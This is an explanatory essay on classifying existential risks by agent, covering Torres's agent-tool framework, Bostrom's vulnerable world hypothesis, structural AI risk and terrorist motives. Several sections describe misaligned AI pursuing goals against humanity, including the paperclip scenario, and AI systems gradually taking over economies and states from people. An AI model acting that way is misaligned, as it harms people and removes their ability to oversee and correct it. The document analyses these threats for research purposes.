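# Agential and non-agential existential risks: how the type of actor changes which catastrophes are plausible

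## Existential risk, and the division into hazards, tools and agents

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. The usual candidates include large asteroids, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Researchers have mostly sorted these dangers by what would physically do the damage. A smaller body of work, which the philosopher Émile P. Torres began in 2016, focuses on the people, groups, states or machines that could cause such a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Risks whose size depends on particular actors are called agential risks. An asteroid strike is a non-agential risk because nobody directs it.

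### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" and, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He graded disasters by how many people they reach and how badly they hurt each person. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and, for the people it destroys, terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. By this definition, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years are not existential risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

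Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of the definition and made the time scale explicit by requiring that the damage fall on all, or almost all, future generations. The paper also names several kinds of failure short of extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never comes near the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly reach. In "flawed realization", it reaches that level but makes miserable use of it.

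The impact of an asteroid several kilometres across could cause human extinction. A nuclear war could cause unrecovered collapse by wrecking industrial civilisation and leaving survivors who never rebuild it, perhaps because their ancestors had already used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach. Bostrom adds that one might expect people to rebuild eventually, so anyone who proposes such a scenario needs to explain why they would not. A world government with good enough surveillance to defeat every revolt could permanently stop humanity from progressing, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

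Tyranny also shows why the word "permanently" is awkward in Bostrom's definition. If a global dictatorship lasts for centuries and then falls, it was never an existential catastrophe under his wording. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, recount that in 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. A takeover could then qualify on the day it happens, because it makes a good future so much less likely, even if luck later brings the regime down. Bostrom's definition remains the standard one.

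Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on the knowledge they have at the time.

None of these definitions mentions a cause. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) points out that whether a risk is existential depends on its consequences, not on its probability or origin. A comet that killed everyone and a murderer who did the same would produce the same existential catastrophe. Sorting risks by source is therefore a second step, and it can be done in more than one way.

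### Sorting by source

Torres divides existential risks into three groups. The oldest is natural risks: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics that arise without human help, and exploding stars. The second is the accidental by-products of industrial civilisation, above all climate change and biodiversity loss. The third is the misuse of "dual-use" technologies. The term originally described things with both civilian and military uses, but recent writing applies it to any technology that people can use for good or ill. Nuclear technology, for example, can generate electricity or arm missiles, and gene editing might be used in medicine or to spread disease deliberately.

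Climate change and biodiversity loss are dangers in themselves, but Torres calls them "context risks" because their largest effect may be to make other dangers worse. A world in disorder is less able to deflect an asteroid or cooperate against a pandemic, and more likely to go to war.

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković in 2008, also has three parts, which cover risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. It separates human-made risks by whether anyone meant harm, whereas Torres separates them by whether someone is using a dangerous technology, so that a laboratory accident and a deliberate attack with the same organism belong together. Torres's division is not clean either, since it puts a disaster at a particle accelerator among the by-products, next to climate change, although an identifiable team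 would have switched the machine on.

Bostrom argues that natural hazards account for little of the existential risk over the next hundred years, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years and scientific models of impacts and eruptions also suggest the risk is small. Humanity has no such record of survival with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. The argument is a reason to worry less about natural hazards, but it does little to establish how large the human-made risks are, and Bostrom acknowledges that no rigorous method can give those a precise probability.

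Beard and Torres object more generally to sorting risks by cause. Researchers who use this method trace the path from trigger to disaster and then look for a place to break it. This works if a few simple paths account for most of the risk, which Beard and Torres doubt. Researchers who share their doubt have begun to study how vulnerable and exposed societies are, whatever the trigger. The objection applies to any scheme that classifies each risk by a single cause, including schemes that list agents as causes.

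### A tool needs an agent

In 2016, Torres added that a technology such as a weapon can cause a catastrophe only when someone (or something) uses it. Torres calls the combination of user and technology an "agent-tool coupling" and writes that "Engineered pandemics require engineers". The literature on existential risk described the technologies at length but contained little about their users, so Torres proposed a new subfield to study the users.

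The two key terms have broad definitions. A tool is any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. An agent is any entity with the capacity to choose its own actions in the world, whatever material it is made of. The last clause is there for a reason: it lets machines in. In Torres's treatment, an AI system with a narrow ability is a tool in the hands of whoever runs it, while a system with human-level intelligence or more, pursuing goals of its own, has become an agent. (The definition itself sets no threshold of intelligence. It asks only about choice.)

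The claim that tools need agents is close to a truism. However, in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, a short sketch that appeared six months before the full paper, Torres (2016) allowed that there might be "one or two exceptions" but did not name them. The claim also applies only to technology, since natural hazards such as supervolcanoes need no agent.

The full paper lists five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligence (a machine that far outstrips human intelligence), idiosyncratic actors with private motives such as revenge, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres did not offer the list as complete, and its contents changed within a single year. The February sketch had four types and did not include states. In December, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), which presented the idea to readers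 of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, left rogue states out of the main list and added negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The types are best read as a first attempt at a classification, since the pairing of agent and tool does not depend on there being five of them.

### By design or by mistake

Agents can cause a catastrophe deliberately or by accident. Torres calls the first "terror" and the second "error", a distinction based entirely on the agent's intention.

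Accidents deserve attention mainly because very few agents want to end the world, but anyone with access to a dangerous enough technology can make a mistake with it. In the *Bulletin* article, Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which 500, or one in 20 million, have a button that would destroy everything. Each of them has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that all 500 get through a decade without doing so is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so disaster within ten years is more than 99 per cent likely.

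The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the 500 are independent of each other, and Torres offers no evidence for the 1 per cent, which is purely illustrative. If the chance of a slip is instead one in ten thousand, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent per decade and roughly 39 per cent over a century. So even if the button-holders are much more careful, a small individual error rate adds up to a large collective one when many people each have the means.

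Real accidents give this some support, though they were on a far smaller scale. False alarms and misread data have brought nuclear-armed states close to war. Torres also cites mistakes at well-regulated government laboratories. One laboratory in the United States contaminated a fairly mild flu sample with a dangerous strain. Torres asks what to expect if many hobbyists do similar work with almost no oversight.

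Bostrom had leaned the other way. For self-replicating machines too small to see, which did not exist then and still do not, Bostrom judged accidental misuse a smaller worry than malicious misuse. Bostrom reasoned that responsible engineers have many ways to make a fatal accident extremely unlikely, whereas an attacker will leave the safeguards out. The disagreement is partly about who holds the technology, since Bostrom's argument works for a few careful builders and Torres's for a world in which almost anyone can build it. Bostrom also conceded that real conditions may fall well short of the engineering ideal, as happened with nuclear technology. It could in principle be used only for power stations, but states built large arsenals and kept them ready to launch at short notice.

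The line between design and mistake is not always clear. A doomsday cult might accidentally set off its catastrophe early, while still preparing for the chosen day. A state might start a nuclear war that it means to keep limited and cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. The state would have intended enormous harm, but not harm on that scale. Torres classifies such cases as error, which is consistent, but it means the category can include very malicious acts. Bostrom mentions a stranger case, in which a government may deliberately make its own weapons or control systems prone to accident because an adversary will fear a threat that nobody fully controls. If an accident then happens, the government will have accepted the risk on purpose without intending the result.

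### Where the idea came from

Torres traces the study of existential risk to the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*. Beard and Torres date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Both Leslie and Bostrom examined possible causes of disaster one at a time, and Bostrom already listed deliberate and accidental misuse separately. They said little about the agents themselves beyond a passing phrase such as "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the next hundred years. Torres credits Rees and other writers with the distinction between error and terror.

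In February 2016 Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, complained that Bostrom's paper contained several taxonomies of risk but none of agents. The distinction between an accident and an attack was by then more than a decade old. Torres's full paper followed in August and the *Bulletin* article in December. Torres then wrote a textbook on existential risk, which was reviewed in the journal *Futures*. *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, the review, identified the role of agents as Torres's special interest.

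Two 2018 papers went further in cataloguing the agents who might destroy the world. One, *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena*, has the same main title as the *Bulletin* article but, unlike that article, surveys real people who had wished for the death of humanity or the end of civilisation.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, revised the framework. The earlier work concentrated on who the agents are and what motivates them. The revision separates their aims from their motives and distinguishes four aims. It also considers the researcher Luke Kemp's rival "Agents of Doom" approach, which focuses on the actors who would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe happened, whether or not they wanted one. Torres proposes combining the two approaches. The abstract dates the original proposal to 2018, but the definitions,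 the pairing of agent and tool, and the list of types all appear in the August 2016 paper, so the date is either a mistake or a reference to the fuller papers of 2018.

Torres's view of the wider field has changed more than the framework has. Much research on existential risk now draws on longtermism, which Torres has come to criticize. Longtermism is the view that shaping the far future should be a moral priority because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Beard and Torres object that few people outside the movement share its values. They also note that its best-known argument can be reversed: if a theory implies that a minuscule reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving vast numbers of living people, perhaps that is a reason to reject the theory. This dispute affects how much weight to give to lost potential, the less familiar half of Bostrom's definition.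 It matters little to the study of people who might try to kill everyone because, as Beard and Torres observe in the same chapter, every mainstream ethical theory seems to treat causing human extinction as a profound wrong.

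## Where the line between agential and non-agential risk falls

Discussions of human extinction usually distinguish threats that come from outside human society from threats that people create. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, uses this division and adds that a more capable civilisation can damage its environment "deliberately or unintentionally". "Agential" is narrower than "human-made". Torres classes climate change, which is human-made, as an accidental by-product of industrial civilisation, but classes the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory as agential error. Both are unintended results of things people chose to do, so it is not obvious why only the escape should count as agential.

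Torres's definitions do not give a reason, because they are broad enough to count a commuter in a petrol car as an agent with a tool. The 2016 paper even treats climate change as an error at one point. Torres argues there that intelligence does not protect a species from blunders, asks whether climate change and biodiversity loss were a mistake, and answers "In a sense, yes", since nobody intended them.

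One could still defend treating climate change and the leak differently, on the grounds that they differ in how much harm a single agent can do. One technician might threaten humanity with a dangerous enough pathogen, but no driver can do so with a car. The label "by-product" does not capture this difference. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* treats the work of the sociologist Ulrich Beck as a forerunner of research on global catastrophes. Beck wrote about the by-products of industrialisation, which include nuclear waste as well as climate change, and nuclear waste comes from a fairly small number of identifiable operators.

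### Three tests

Defining agential risk by intent to harm would include the saboteur and the doomsday cult, but it would exclude every kind of error, which is half of Torres's framework, and it would not separate the leak from climate change. Intention is also a matter of degree. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide harms from AI, includes a category of "willful indifference", in which a company foresees harm as a side effect of pursuing profit and carries on anyway. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse.

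One way to draw the line is to ask whether a single choice or slip is enough to bring about the catastrophe. This test gives the same answers as Torres for the leak and climate change. Critch and Russell begin with a related question, whether one unified group is primarily accountable for the technology that does the damage, and only then ask what the group expected or intended. A laboratory whose AI system leaks is such a group, but there is none in a "tragedy of the commons", where many users ruin something they share.

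No decision is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. A launch order has no effect without missiles that other people built and crews who obey. The test of whether a decision is enough therefore has to take the surrounding circumstances as given, but then it classes too many catastrophes as agential. If the climate were already at a tipping point, one more tonne of carbon dioxide would be enough to push it over, and the catastrophe would count as the work of whoever emitted that tonne.

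In the substitution test, we imagine a different agent in the same position. The risk is agential if the outcome changes, but if almost anyone would have done the same, the danger comes from the position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) present the underlying idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observe that explanations in terms of misuse or accident usually focus on one agent whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. In many situations, they argue, the risk would "basically be left unchanged" if that one agent had behaved better.

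This test also has a flaw. Suppose two terrorists, unknown to each other, are each about to carry out the same attack. The terrorists are clearly the problem, but replacing either one with a peaceful person would not prevent the attack, because the other would still carry it out.

### Eight cases

The table gives the result of each test for eight cases, assuming that each event grows into an existential catastrophe. "Yes" means the case is agential by that test.

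| Case | Does someone intend the catastrophe? | Is one decision enough? | Would a different agent have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | No | No | No |
| Asteroid whose deflection someone sabotages | Yes | Yes, given the asteroid | Yes |
| Natural pandemic that governments neglect | No | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Laboratory leak | No | Yes | Depends how many people one replaces |
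| Nuclear launch on a false alarm | No | Yes, given the arsenals | Depends on the procedures |
| Arms race | No | No | Not if the rivals keep racing |
| Climate change | No | No | Not for an ordinary emitter |
| Misaligned AI (an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests) | Not its developers | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the competition |

Each test classifies a plain asteroid strike as non-agential and the sabotaged deflection (a "spoiler attack") as agential, although the asteroid is the same in both. A natural hazard can therefore become an agential risk once people can stop it, because the danger then depends partly on whether they do and whether anyone interferes.

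The neglected pandemic is a case of people failing to act. Neglect usually consists of years of small budgets and postponed plans rather than one decision, so the single-decision test is hard to apply. The substitution test works better because it compares this government with others. If most of them would have prepared, this government's failings matter. If nearly all would have spent the money elsewhere, the explanation probably lies in what voters reward or in how little any country gains by preparing alone.

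Whether a laboratory leak passes the substitution test depends on how many people one replaces. In Torres's example, 500 people might each press a doomsday button by accident. Replacing one of them with someone who never slips lowers the chance of disaster within ten years by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so a model case of agential error fails the test. But replacing all 500 with much more careful people removes most of the danger.

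An officer who launches missiles on a false alarm intends to launch them and knows that many people will die, but mistakenly believes an attack is under way and does not intend to end civilisation. Whether someone else would have done the same depends on the procedures. If crews have only a few minutes to decide and are trained to trust the screen, almost anyone will act in much the same way. If they have more time and more freedom to doubt the warning, the outcome depends more on the officer's character.

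With misaligned AI, it is unclear whose intention matters. The developers presumably don't want a catastrophe, and the machine might kill people without wanting them dead. In a familiar thought experiment that Torres retells, it needs the atoms in human bodies to make paperclips. Such a system may or may not be an agent. If it is, it clearly passes the substitution test, because a machine with different goals would have acted differently. The developers may not pass the same test, because a competing company might have built something very similar a few months later.

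Arms races and climate change get a no in every column, just as the asteroid does. This is odd, since people cause both and could in principle stop them. "Non-agential" covers dangers with no human cause and dangers with too many human causes for any one to stand out.

### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about such dangers in AI, where analysts had mostly sorted risks into accidents and misuse. They object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so prevention means changing a malicious person's motives, taking away their access, or making an engineer more careful or competent. They add a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and competitive environment in which people make their choices. They suggest that asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

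Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this constraint helped to cause and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways contributed, but if that interpretation is right, they did harm while working as intended.

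Nuclear deterrence could go wrong in a similar way. It depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting war could be fought without AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

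Competition can also influence how a technology is designed. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that, according to later investigations, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but would have faced the same pressure. The crash was therefore both an accident and the result of a structural cause.

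An arms race combines these pressures. Each state would prefer that nobody had the weapon, but fears being the only one without it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. If officials in every state reason this way, each state needs only to suspect that the others are adopting the weapons to do the same.

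Calling a risk "structural" can also make people seem less responsible than they are. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber case shows why that can mislead, since competition explains why the engineers were tempted but does not excuse what they did. Another forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns that defining "structural risk" as any risk in which structural causes are especially important will give the category "vague boundaries".

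### Catastrophe without a culprit

Two recent accounts of AI risk go further and describe an existential catastrophe that nobody directs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent machine causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, smaller harms build up and interact until society is so much less resilient that a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which individually seem minor, and to the steady growth of nuclear arsenals.

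The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

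Criminals and bioterrorists are active well before the attack on the grids, which Kasirzadeh calls "orchestrated", but no single person need have planned the collapse itself. The attackers may have wanted only blackouts, and a different shock might have done the same damage in a society that fragile. If so, the collapse is non-agential by both the intention test and the substitution test. It is agential by the single-decision test, because the attack was enough to cause it, given everything that had happened before.

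*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that involves no attack. The paper starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and a government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content.

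If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken together. Workers lose their wages and with them their power as consumers. A state that taxes AI profits comes to resemble an oil-rich state that can ignore its population. It can also automate its police and army, who might once have refused orders. Attempts to repair one system may strain another. If governments redistributed the new wealth, for instance, people would come to depend on the state for their income just as it stopped needing them. By the end, humans can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may be unable to secure even their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that this requires no "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems", and that each system might be doing exactly what its operators asked.

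Competition makes gradual disempowerment hard to stop. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist will "eventually be displaced" by those who do not. This is a stronger claim than saying that one person's effort is too small to matter, as with climate change. A household that gives up its car has little effect on the climate, but it does not usually disappear as a result. In gradual disempowerment, competition actually replaces the people who behave differently, so the process continues.

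*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates risks of this type as unintentional and "multi-agent", which fits both accounts. But the accounts are arguments and scenarios, and neither shows that the process is under way or would run to the end. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that might slow the slide, such as political movements against AI. Citizens do resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's account, but this only leads governments to watch them more closely. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, find a similar technological determinism in the dominant approach to existential risk as a whole.

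The objection is fair, though it is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not simply notice and coordinate. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which is plausible but not inevitable. Competitors cannot drive a company out of business for obeying a rule that binds them too, so participants can together control an outcome that none of them controls alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have sometimes agreed on such rules, as in the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

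### Are states and companies agents?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, rather than just a number of people doing the same thing. To qualify, a group must form beliefs and aims and act on them in a reasonably consistent way. One of their main arguments rests on a puzzle about voting.

A company's rule is to release a product only if it is both profitable and safe. Of its three directors, Ana thinks the product is profitable and safe, Ben thinks it is profitable but unsafe, and Carla thinks it is safe but unprofitable. A majority thinks it is profitable and a majority thinks it is safe, but only Ana favours release. If the board votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, the company will release a product that two of its three directors oppose. If the board votes directly on release,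 it will refuse, while officially holding that the product meets both conditions. To stay consistent, the company must sometimes adopt a position that most of its directors reject.

Knowing what a company's members want is not always enough to predict what the company will do. Its procedures also matter, and they can outlast everyone who works there. Torres's definition of an agent allows for such groups, which is how rogue states could be on the list of dangerous agents. When a government goes to war, it makes sense to speak of one decision, even though thousands of people helped prepare it.

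Not every group of people is an agent. An industry, for example, has no procedure for reaching a common decision. Critch and Russell remark that the fossil fuel industry has become very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. The companies may do this simply because they have the same interests, though from a distance they look like one agent defending itself. Humanity as a whole is even further from being an agent, so it is slightly misleading to call climate change "our" mistake.

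If groups such as governments count as agents, some of the eight cases involve far fewer actors. Climate change involves billions of people but fewer than two hundred governments, and an arms race may involve only two. A change in a state's policy then makes a great difference, though replacing a minister might change nothing.

### A matter of degree

If the number of agents matters this much, a better question than "agential or not?" is how many of them would have to act differently at the same time for the risk to fall substantially. The answer is one for the sabotaged deflection and two for the two terrorists, which removes the flaw in the substitution test. A false alarm may depend on a few officers or on the people who wrote their instructions. An arms race needs at least two governments to change course together, and gradual disempowerment would probably need most of the large economies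 to do so. If nobody has the means to deflect an asteroid, no number of people would be enough. The two ends of this scale are very different, but there is no natural place between them to draw a line.

A risk can be both highly agential and highly structural, because removing either cause may be enough to prevent the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, and that either a calmer leader or longer warning times alone would reduce this to 2 per cent. Each change would remove four-fifths of the risk, so the shares attributable to the leader and the warning system would add up to 160 per cent rather than 100.

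The same difficulty arises in sorting real lists of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from the published literature, records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk and whether the cause is intentional. Sources consistently describe misuse as intentional and caused by humans. They tend to describe a few other problems, such as unfair discrimination, as unintentional effects of AI systems. Their descriptions of many of the remaining risks vary much more, and *The AI risk repository* suggests that these risks may be more contested or more complex.

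Whether an agent intended harm is closer to a yes-or-no question, though indifference and negligence are hard to classify. Intention works better for separating terror from error within agential risk than for separating agential from non-agential risk.

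## The case for studying the agents

Torres's case for studying dangerous actors as well as dangerous technologies has four steps. Destructive technologies do no harm until someone uses them. Different people would use them differently, and many would never use them at all. Researchers can find out who would use them and how. Governments can then use that knowledge to make a catastrophe less likely. Few would dispute the first step, but the other three need support. The most serious objection to the project is that the differences between people, though real, don't matter.

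### Two worlds

Torres uses a thought experiment to support the claim that differences between people matter. World X has many technologies that could each wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, and its inhabitants are warlike. Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, even though counting only the technologies would make X seem more dangerous. In the *Bulletin* version, Torres also varies access to the weapons. Nearly every citizen of the peaceful world has access, compared with only a quarter of the population in the other world, which is full of psychopaths.

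The example shows that knowing which weapons exist in two worlds is not enough to rank them by risk, but it gives each world only one kind of inhabitant. The real world has about eight billion people, most of whom would fit in well enough on X and a few of whom belong on Y. If everyone in a mixed world had the weapons, its safety would depend on those few, however good-natured the rest were. The thought experiment doesn't establish how small that minority would have to be for the world to be safe. It also deals only with deliberate destruction. Torres sees no sign that good character makes people less prone to mistakes, so the peaceful world might still destroy itself by accident.

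Torres makes a larger concession in the *Bulletin*, that humans have hardly changed in 30,000 years and are unlikely to evolve new traits in the coming decades, whereas their technology has changed dramatically. The worlds of 1950 and 2050 will therefore probably differ far more in their weapons than in their inhabitants. This makes technology the first place to look for why the risk has grown. Studying agents instead helps explain who would use a given technology and how others might stop them.

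Torres suggests matching agents to tools. A negative utilitarian who wanted to end suffering by ending all human life would look for a weapon that kills everyone, because the survivors of a partial disaster would suffer even more. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out, so a follower of his would probably avoid such a weapon. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), an assessment of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, makes the same point about a real group. RISE, a band of radical environmentalists, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so a method that left the planet uninhabitable would have been useless to them. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that police and intelligence services who understand these motives can more easily decide which groups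 to watch.

These are deductions from what people say they believe. They help only if those people act on their doctrines and have more than one weapon to choose from. Someone desperate enough might use whatever weapon was available.

### Someone will always want to

The objection to studying the agents is that, among eight billion people, a few will always want to destroy everything, whatever anyone learns about them. The wish for destruction would then be effectively constant, and the risk would depend only on how many people have the means. Exploring motive would therefore be a waste of time. Kallenborn and Ackerman state this view before they answer it.

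The best support for the objection is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

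Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require material that is very hard and expensive to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from common household objects. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. A government might have closed every physics department, but the excluded students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Somebody would then have published it, perhaps on principle, so the person who gives everyone access to a weapon may not want to hurt anybody.

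After that, Bostrom expects many cities to fall to nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who "want to 'see what would happen'". In his optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down completely, and the fighting ends only when nobody can build a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It is the claim that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's term for roughly the present state of the world. In this condition, the police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and states have no dependable way of solving global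 problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense without being at much risk of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

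Bostrom argues that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose to do it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the threatened punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, who would not need to coordinate or even know of each other. Bostrom has no data for the figure, but he points out that malicious hackers already act out of ideology, greed and curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

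### Why a group needs a doctrine

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that at least a handful of people want to exterminate humanity, but argue that scattered individuals can do little to achieve it. On every route they examine, one person would currently find it much harder to cause existential harm than a group would, and in most cases every member of the group would have to share the aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family obligation, romantic attachment or a taste for excitement, but hardly anyone would help end the world for such reasons. That leaves ideology, and far fewer ideologies than private grievances could lead to such a goal. They name three plausible candidates: the belief that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strict form of negative utilitarianism.

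As a rough calculation, suppose that one person in a million is willing to help cause an existential catastrophe, and that one such person picks four colleagues at random. The chance that all four are also willing is 1 in 10²⁴. Conspirators therefore have to find each other or make converts, and a shared doctrine helps with both. A doctrine also tends to leave traces, such as writings and followers, which private despair may not.

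The reply is weaker if one small group is enough. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five moderately skilled people a year to produce. If it were a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that could kill billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He cites al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, as evidence that such groups exist. Both tried to acquire nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them.

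Aum is better evidence than al-Qaeda. Aum's leader believed that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. Al-Qaeda, as Torres points out, wanted to change humanity rather than destroy it, and would have had good reason to avoid a weapon that killed everyone, including its own supporters. Bostrom's argument about the five-person team therefore depends partly on differences between agents that the objection treats as irrelevant.

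The protection could also be temporary, because the number of people an attack requires depends on technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, but they expect that advances in technology may lower the barriers considerably.

### How access and motive combine

Suppose that *N* people have access to a weapon and that one use is enough to cause a catastrophe. Each person independently uses it in a given year with probability *f*. By the same arithmetic as for Torres's 500 button-holders, the yearly risk is

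1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The table takes *f* to be one in 10 million. The figure is purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

| People with access | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if *f* is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 63% | 39% |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Making each person half as likely to use the weapon halves the risk if 10,000 people have it, but makes almost no difference if 100 million do. To bring the risk for 100 million people back down to 0.1 per cent, *f* would have to fall to one in 100 billion. At that rate, if all eight billion people alive had the weapon, one of them would use it about once every twelve years.

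The formula treats access and motive almost identically, even though this result seems to support the objection. The risk depends essentially on *N* multiplied by *f*, so taking the weapon away from half of the 100 million would also leave the yearly risk at 99.3 per cent. Access seems more important because it can change so much more. A technique that a few hundred specialists understand today might be available to millions in a few decades, whereas nobody knows how to make a whole population thousands of times less willing to kill.

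*f* is the rate among the people who have access, so it depends on who they are and isn't fixed for the human species. Bostrom uses this in his example of a dangerous new technique that might at first be too difficult for anyone except trained scientists in a certain kind of laboratory. Screening job applicants more closely could then reduce the risk noticeably for several years, giving other people time to prepare defences. Screening works only if employers know what to look for, and research on agents would help them learn this.

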